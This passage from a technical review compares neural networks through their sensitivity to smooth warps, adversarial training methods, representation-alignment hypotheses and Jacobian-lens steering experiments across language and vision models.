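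Any two finite groups of networks have a contrast with extreme eigenvectors, even if they differ only by chance, so the separation needs something to compare it with. There were three controls:

| Warps | How they were chosen | Separation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrast directions | Extreme eigenvectors of ΔG | 1.10 |
| Random contrast | Random directions in the family, ranked by their contrast | 0.43 |
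| Pooled sensitivity | Directions to which the groups together respond strongly, ranked by their contrast | 0.31 |
| Shuffled labels | Contrast directions computed after mixing up which network belongs to which group | 0.03 |

The shuffled labels show that the procedure doesn't separate the two groups by itself. The pooled directions show that strong sensitivity isn't enough to separate them, and the random directions show that the eigenvectors do better than a random search. All four sets of warps act on the same networks, so a difference in the overall size of the two groups' logits can't explain why the contrast directions did best. That difference could still affect the value of 1.10, because doubling all of a network's logits doubles its probe score.

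The number of warps made little difference, with a separation of 1.16 for one warp per side, 1.10 for two and 1.08 for four. A secondary test used the average probe score to predict which group an unseen network belonged to. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the contrast directions scored 0.874 and the random ones 0.795. The gap is much narrower here, so many smooth warps can partly distinguish the two kinds of network.

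The contrast directions beat each of the three controls in all ten splits, which gives p = 9.77 × 10⁻⁴ in a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the smallest value possible with ten splits. If the contrast directions were no better than a control, each split would be equally likely to favour either, and the probability that all ten favoured the contrast directions would be 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024. The p-value is therefore the same for all three controls and doesn't measure how far ahead the contrast directions were. The test also assumes that the splits are independent, but they reuse the same 20 networks and the same pool of images, so ten consistent splits are weaker evidence than ten experiments with newly trained networks would be.

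The two groups differ in training as well as architecture. The ResNets were trained for up to 200 passes through the data and the transformers for up to 300, with different optimisers, so Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani describe the comparison as one between trained model families.

### Standard and robust training

The second experiment used only ResNet-18, trained in four ways. Standard training reduces the average error on unaltered images. The other three aim at robustness to small pixel changes, here up to 8 steps out of 255 for each pixel value.

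- **PGD training** searches for the pixel change that most increases the network's error on each image, by projected gradient descent (repeated small steps that stay within the limit), and trains the network on the altered image. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, write the general form as a minimum over the network's weights of a maximum over the allowed changes.
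- **TRADES**, introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), trains on the original image and adds a penalty when the network's predictions for the original and altered images differ.
- **MART**, which Zou, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, trains on the altered image and adds a similar penalty, which counts more for images on which the network gives the correct class a low probability.

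Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani computed contrast directions from the last layer before classification and measured the separation for all six pairs of methods:

| Networks compared | Separation |
| --- | --- |
| Standard and PGD | 0.99 |
| Standard and TRADES | 1.22 |
| Standard and MART | 1.14 |
| PGD and TRADES | 0.28 |
| TRADES and MART | 0.22 |
| PGD and MART | −0.01 |

The contrast directions beat all three controls in every comparison between standard and robust networks and between TRADES and MART, but not between PGD and MART.

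Robust training against pixel changes therefore altered how networks respond to smooth warps, even though the training used no warps. The large separations don't show whether it changed the shape of the networks' sensitivity or only its size. Suppose a robust network had the same operator as a standard one, divided by ten. The contrast would be nine tenths of the standard operator, and its top and bottom eigenvectors would be the warps to which both networks respond most and least. The standard network would probably lose much more margin to the first than to the second, the robust network would lose little to either, and the separation would still be large. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly reduces sensitivity to pixel noise, so this possibility is serious. Probes built from the shape-only contrast could distinguish a change in shape from a change in size,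 but Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani report none.

They present the experiment as isolating the training objective, but the standard networks also used batches of 512 images instead of 256, a different learning-rate schedule, and softened labels, which tend to limit the size of the logits. The three robust methods shared one recipe, so the three smaller separations are cleaner evidence about the objectives.

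### Reading a separation near zero

The figure of −0.01 means that warps chosen to separate PGD from MART networks failed to separate new networks of the same two kinds. The experiment detected no difference under this family of smooth warps, but this does not establish that the two methods produce networks with the same sensitivities.

Even within the family, a real difference could have gone undetected. Each split used three networks per method to find the directions and two to test them, and three may be too few to distinguish a small difference from the variation between training runs. Differences that reverse from one image to another cancel in a shared direction, and differences in the slope of the margin cancel when the score averages over signs. To argue that the methods are equivalent, a researcher would have to say in advance how large a separation would matter, then show that the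 confidence interval excludes it. The same design, with the same number of networks, detected a separation of 0.22 between TRADES and MART, so a difference of that size between PGD and MART would probably have shown up. The result for PGD and MART was also weak at two earlier layers, so it doesn't depend on the choice of the last layer.

The figure does not cover pixel noise. Around any one image, the warps cover at most 32 of the 3,072 directions in pixel space, and agreement on some directions does not show whether there is agreement on the rest. PGD and MART train networks to resist pixel changes in different ways, so one would first look for a difference under pixel changes.

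The choice of perturbation family can even reverse the conclusion about whether stronger PGD training makes networks more robust to geometric changes. Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks with increasing numbers of PGD steps and then tested them on two kinds of geometric change, each computed to cause errors. As the number of steps rose, accuracy under local warps rose steadily on three image datasets, while accuracy under rotations and translations tended to fall.

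*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that such a conflict is unavoidable in a simple classification problem, where no classifier can resist both pixel noise and small image shifts well. Each input has one reliable feature at a known position and many weak features. Pixel noise can overwhelm the weak features, so a classifier resists noise by depending on the reliable one. But a small shift can move the reliable feature and hide it among the others, so a classifier resists shifts by ignoring the positions where that feature might land.

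These results don't predict what a pixel-noise comparison of PGD and MART would show, because they concern the worst change in a family, while Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani's operators average over images. That comparison would be straightforward to run, since the networks already exist and replacing the warps with the random pixel directions from the layer-matching experiment would give new contrast directions to test in the same way.

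## Perturbing internal states and reading the output

Most of the comparisons so far change a network's input and measure how a layer responds. Researchers can also change the input and read the network's output, or change a layer's activity directly and read the output. The chain rule relates these three measurements. If a is the part of the network that turns the input into a layer's activity h, and b is the part that turns h into output scores, then the Jacobian of the whole network is J_b J_a, the product of the Jacobians of b and a.

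| What changes | What the researcher reads | Jacobian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Layer | J_a |
| Input | Output | J_b J_a |
| Layer | Output | J_b |

Two networks can have the same Jacobian from input to output but different Jacobians from input to layer and from layer to output. For example, a network might have a layer of two units and two output scores whose gradients with respect to those units are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Doubling the first unit's activity and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. But it changes the layer's pullback metric, and it changes the gradients to (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), which increases the angle between them from 90 to 127 degrees.

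Agreement on both parts doesn't guarantee agreement on the whole either. Rotating the layer's activity changes neither the pullback metric of a nor the angles between the output gradients. If a second network has the same b but its layer activity is rotated by a quarter turn, both comparisons show perfect agreement, but its outputs respond to different changes in the input.

### Changing the input and reading the output

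In *Great Minds Think Alike*, Wang, Siskind and Wang (2024) studied input salience, the gradient of a class's logit with respect to every pixel. They trained convolutional networks and ResNets of many widths on small images, then averaged the cosine similarity between two networks' gradients over the test images. The similarity rose with the width of either network. It was also higher between a wide network and a narrow one than between two narrow networks of the same design.

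This would happen if gradient directions scattered around a mean direction that all widths share, and scattered less in wider networks. The expected cosine between networks of two different widths would then be √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the expected cosines between two networks of the first width and two of the second. For example, if the expected cosine is 0.04 between two narrow networks and 0.25 between two wide ones, it would be 0.10 between a narrow network and a wide one.

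To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues trained 100 networks at each of several widths and averaged the gradient directions for each width. Within an architecture, the averages for different widths had cosines close to 1. Averaging removes most of the variation between networks, so individual networks may agree poorly even when their averages agree well. If the gradient directions of any two networks had a cosine of only 0.10, the averages of two separate sets of 100 would have a cosine of about 0.92.

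The shared direction is useful for attacking a network whose gradients are unknown. Pixel changes computed from the average gradient lowered other networks' scores for the class more than changes computed from any single network's gradient did. The experiments used only small datasets. They also used only one gradient per image from each network, so they don't show whether wider networks also agree on how pixels affect the other classes.

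### The Platonic hypothesis and its revision

The Platonic representation hypothesis also predicts that networks will agree more as they get larger. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, where they describe models as converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. As evidence, they report that vision and language models measure the distances between data points more similarly as the models get larger.

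*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but argues that they can't converge to a statistical model of reality, because such a model isn't a representation. It also points out that the theory supporting convergence assumes each sensor records the underlying events one-to-one.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) question the measurements in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showing that CKA between unrelated representations rises with the number of units. For two unrelated networks with d uncorrelated, equally variable units each, linear CKA on n inputs is about d/(n + d), or 0.5 with 1,024 units and 1,024 inputs. Many studies also report the highest score over all pairs of layers, which grows by chance as networks get deeper.

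Their correction shuffles how inputs are paired between the two models and recomputes the score many times. The corrected score is zero unless the original exceeds a threshold set by the shuffled scores, usually their 95th percentile. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching text. Linear CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction. The correlation for nearest-neighbour agreement, the share of each input's ten closest inputs that two models have in common, stayed at about 0.85.

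Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other. They found no similar agreement on the distances between close inputs. They describe their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because two representations with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, likewise place the Platonic claim near the strong end of a range of alignment criteria and the neighbour-based evidence for it near the weak end.

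"Local" means something different here than in comparisons of Jacobians. An image's nearest neighbours are other images, which may differ from it in almost every pixel, so evidence for either hypothesis does not establish how sensitive the representations are to small changes in an image.

### The Jacobian lens

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) ask whether models also agree on how their internal states affect their outputs. They use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*.

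A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it has a hidden state, a list of numbers, for each token's position. To score a possible next token t, it takes the dot product of the final hidden state with a fixed output vector uₜ and rescales the result. The J-lens traces this output vector back to an earlier layer ℓ:

1. Choose a passage and a position p in it. Compute the Jacobian of the final hidden state at p, and at every later position, with respect to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position p. Add these Jacobians together.
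2. Average the sums over many positions and passages to get a single matrix, J_ℓ.
3. For each token t, compute the J-lens vector vₜ = J_ℓᵀuₜ.

A small change δ to the hidden state raises the token's score by about vₜᵀδ on average, before the final rescaling. Among changes of a given size, the one along vₜ raises it most. Murphy and Brostow call the geometry of the vectors vₜ the model's J-space, while Gurnee and colleagues use the term for sums of these vectors with non-negative weights.

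Hidden states in different models have different coordinates and often different widths, so we can't compare the vectors entry by entry. But moving a hidden state along vₛ, the vector for word s, changes the score of word t in proportion to vₜᵀvₛ. The table of these products has one row and one column per word in every model, so we can compare the tables instead. The chosen words therefore determine which perturbations the comparison includes and which effects on the output it counts.

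### What the averaging keeps

The sensitivity operator F averages squared responses, but the J-lens averages the responses themselves, so effects with opposite signs cancel in the J-lens. If a push raises the score of "bank" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average squared effect is 4 and its average effect is zero. The push is therefore absent from J-space even though it changes the score in every context.

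Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, write the length of the averaged response as the product of the response's average strength, its consistency across later token positions, and its consistency across contexts. They warn that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians it averages, and show large differences in four open language models. J-space is therefore better evidence about a word's general effect than about what happens in a particular prompt.

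Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that if hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear prediction of later states from earlier ones. For example, the function h³ has an average derivative of 3 when h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the best-fitting line also has a slope of 3. But if h is always close to 1 or −1, the average derivative is still about 3, while the best-fitting line has a slope of about 1.

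Ostrow and colleagues point out that real hidden states are far from Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, an open language model, Yan and colleagues found that the error this causes and the error from treating the later layers as linear are both smaller in layers closer to the output. J-lens results are therefore least reliable for early layers.

### Agreement among language models

Murphy and Brostow compared 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They used 1,456 English words that are single tokens in every family, and averaged the Jacobians over up to 256 short passages of encyclopedia text. They then subtracted each model's average vector, computed the cosine between every pair of words, and compared the resulting tables using a version of CKA that gives unrelated tables an average score of zero. This version corrects for the effect of width that Gröger and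 colleagues identified.

| Vectors compared | CKA between families |
| --- | --- |
| J-lens vectors, first block of layers | 0.50 |
| J-lens vectors, 87% of the way to the output | 0.78 |
| Output vectors alone | 0.64 |
| J-lens vectors, random layers but trained output vectors | 0.57 |
| Hidden-state activity | 0.76 |
| J-lens vectors, word labels shuffled | 0.002 |

The CKA of 0.78 between J-spaces should be compared with a baseline of about 0.6. Each block of a transformer adds to the hidden state, so the output vectors pass back through even untrained blocks almost unchanged, and models agree substantially on those vectors. The trained layers add to this agreement, because the J-spaces still have a CKA of 0.54 late in the network after Murphy and Brostow remove what the output vectors predict. When they instead remove statistics about which words occur together in text, the score only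 falls from 0.78 to 0.72.

Agreement is lower at the first block than for the output vectors alone. This could mean that the models process early hidden states differently, or that the averaged Jacobian is a poor summary over so many layers.

Agreement also rises with model size, but mostly below one billion parameters. The result is therefore stronger evidence that model families agree substantially than that they keep converging as models grow.

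### Moving a word's vector between models

The J-lens is built from derivatives, which describe small changes, so Murphy and Brostow tested it with large ones. At nearly every position in a passage, they added a vector in the direction of vₛ with the length of a typical hidden state. In 18 of 19 models, this made s the top prediction for at least 92% of the words tested. The predicted effects on other words had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the actual effects, so the first-order description is still informative for changes this large but misses a good deal.

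They then fitted a rotation from one model's J-space to another's using 6,000 words, and used it to transfer the vectors of 300 other words. If the transfer works, adding the rotated vector for "dog" should change the receiving model's scores for "puppy" and "carburetor" in the same way as adding that model's own vector for "dog". The table gives the rank correlation between the two sets of changes over 2,499 words, averaged over 56 transfers between families.

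| Method of transfer | Middle layers | Late layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation, after adjusting for each model's own variances | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Best linear map between output vectors alone | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Murphy and Brostow report that a rotation recovers 92% of the best linear map's steering effect. That figure is the ratio of these correlations, so it describes the pattern of side effects, not how strongly the vector promotes its own word. The rotation was slightly better than the linear map at promoting the intended word in the middle layers, where it made that word the top prediction 95.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the linear map.

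These correlations show that the rotated vector is a good substitute for the receiving model's own vector, but both vectors act on the same model. A more direct test of agreement is to push two models from different families towards the same word, each with its own vector, and compare the side effects on other words. The side effects had a correlation of 0.44 to 0.51 with J-lens vectors and 0.62 to 0.68 with vectors taken from activations, so the models agree only moderately.

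### Why angles are comparable

In the example at the start of this section, stretching one unit changed the angle between two gradients without changing the output. Murphy and Brostow prove that this can't happen in language models. If it could, the angles in J-space would partly reflect an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Language models rescale each hidden state to a fixed length before a block uses it. After a stretch, the rescaling affects different states by different amounts, and no linear change to the weights applied to them can undo this. Only a rotation, combined with an equal scaling of all directions, leaves the computation unchanged.

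Their proof makes the angles within one model meaningful but doesn't explain why two models have similar angles. Two sets of vectors have proportional tables of dot products exactly when a rotation and a rescaling turn one set into the other, so the success of the rotation is closely tied to the high CKA. Murphy and Brostow suggest that both arise because models learn the same relationships between concepts from different data, as the Platonic hypothesis proposes, but they leave testing this explanation to future work.

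### Image classifiers trained without text

Agreement between language models might come from similar training text, so Murphy and Brostow also tested 19 vision transformers. These were trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 numbered classes, without the class names. Each class has its own output vector, which the J-lens traces back to the image patches. The researchers used the names only to match classes with words.

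They fitted rotations on nearly 600 class names and tested them on 120 others, leaving out close relatives of the test classes. Transfer worked in both directions for all 437 pairs of models, but it was weak compared with the receiving model's own vector:

| Transfer | Rise in target's logit | Rise from receiver's own vector | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model to image classifier | 3.10 | 13.5 | 23% |
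| Image classifier to language model | 3.11 | 15.7 | 20% |

The rises are relative to the average change in the other classes' or words' logits. Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, 23% overstates the effect on probabilities. A rise of 3.10 multiplies the target's odds against a typical alternative by about 22, while a rise of 13.5 multiplies them by about 730,000. The best linear map reached only 27% and 23%, so restricting the map to a rotation isn't the main cause of the weakness.

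About two-thirds of the increase in image classifiers also went to closely related classes. Much of the shared structure may therefore concern broad categories, such as dogs, rather than particular breeds. Even the remaining third isn't entirely independent of language, because ImageNet's hierarchy comes from WordNet, a database of English words.

### When activations and output sensitivity disagree

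Networks can have similar activations and different J-spaces, or similar J-spaces and different activations, because the output may depend on directions in which activity varies little. Ostrow and colleagues report that Gurnee and colleagues found that J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in activations. Ostrow and colleagues also prove that directions selected by averaging Jacobians can account for arbitrarily much or little of this variance.

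Comparing J-spaces can give a very different result from comparing activations. For example, two networks might each have a layer with two uncorrelated units. The first unit has variance 1 and determines the output, while the second has variance 9 and does not affect the output. If the networks share the first unit but have unrelated second units, their J-spaces are identical, but linear CKA between their activations is only 1/82, or about 0.01. Two networks with identical activations can also have completely different J-spaces if their later layers use different units.

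Murphy and Brostow found examples of both kinds when they compared vision models with language models. The two rows of the table use different measures, so their values aren't comparable.

| Vision model and measure | J-space | Activations | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO, corrected share of common neighbours | 0.140 | 0.215 | 0.174, J-space with random blocks |
| Qwen3-VL, correlation between tables of cosines | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.12, shuffled activations (99th percentile) |

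The DINO models are image encoders that learn without labels. Since they have no class scores, Murphy and Brostow kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on top of it. The resulting J-spaces aligned with language models less than those of encoders with random blocks and a newly fitted classifier. The DINO models' alignment was still 0.140, ten times the value for shuffled labels (0.014), although Murphy and Brostow say that these models don't appear to align in J-space. A more accurate reading is that training the encoder added no alignment beyond what the classifier provides with random blocks.

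Qwen3-VL is a vision–language model that answers questions about images. Murphy and Brostow traced its answer words back to the image patches in its vision encoder. There, J-space aligned with language models, but the patch activations did not detectably align. They took the difference between a text-only model's vectors for "elephant" and "dog", rotated it, and added it to the patches of a dog photograph, and Qwen3-VL identified an elephant. When they changed the patches in only one half of an image showing two dogs, Qwen3-VL identified the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests across several pairs of objects.

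The low value for Qwen3-VL's activations may partly reflect how the researchers measured them. They averaged patches over whole photographs whose captions mentioned a word, so the averages also included other objects and the background. With rotations fitted on the same 512 words, J-lens vectors made Qwen3-VL name the new object in 80% of tests, while activations did so in 41%. When the researchers refitted the rotations on a different set of classes and took activations from clean crops of single objects, the rates were closer, at 58% for J-lens vectors and 47% for activations. The activations therefore contain usable information about objects, even though a comparison without a fitted map doesn't detect it.

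### The readout is part of the comparison

The video encoder V-JEPA 2 also learns without labels, by predicting hidden parts of videos. Its developers later trained a classifier on top of it, with four attention layers and a linear layer, to recognise 174 actions, such as pushing something from left to right. When Murphy and Brostow traced the action scores back through this classifier, V-JEPA 2's J-space aligned with the J-spaces of two supervised video models about as strongly as those two aligned with each other. Replacing the encoder's blocks with random ones sharply reduced the alignment, so the classifier alone doesn't explain it.

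Learning without labels therefore doesn't rule out alignment in J-space. But the contrast between V-JEPA 2 and DINO doesn't show why their results differ. V-JEPA 2 has a more complex classifier than DINO's linear one, processes video rather than still images, and was compared with video models rather than language models. Fitting both kinds of classifier to both encoders, and comparing every combination with the same models, would separate these explanations.

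The readout can also create most of the agreement. CLIP and SigLIP2 each train an image encoder together with a text encoder, whose output for a word serves as that word's output vector. Murphy and Brostow found that image encoders with random weights agreed with one another in J-space about as much as trained ones did when both used the trained text encoders. A J-space therefore depends on both the encoder and its readout, so attributing agreement to the encoder requires a control that pairs the same readout with an untrained encoder.

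### Other words and contexts

Murphy and Brostow conclude that models converge in how they act on representations as well as in how they represent the world. Their evidence from language models concerns the average effect of a hidden state on the scores of common English words that are single tokens. Different samples of these words gave nearly the same alignment, but the samples don't test concepts that need several tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of "photoperiodism". If the J-lens shows only the token "photo", a researcher can't tell whether the hidden state concerns photoperiodism or another word that starts with "photo".

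The choice of contexts has been tested less. Recomputing the J-lens on web pages instead of encyclopedia text changed one small model's alignment by at most 0.02. However, Yan and colleagues found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians, and that the J-lens identified intermediate concepts much better when it used only the strongest 10% to 20% of positions. Weighting positions differently might also change which models appear to agree.

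As with MSA, comparing the models one context at a time would reveal differences that cancel out in the average. For example, in one model a push might raise the score of "bank" in texts about rivers and lower it in texts about money, while in another model it does the reverse.
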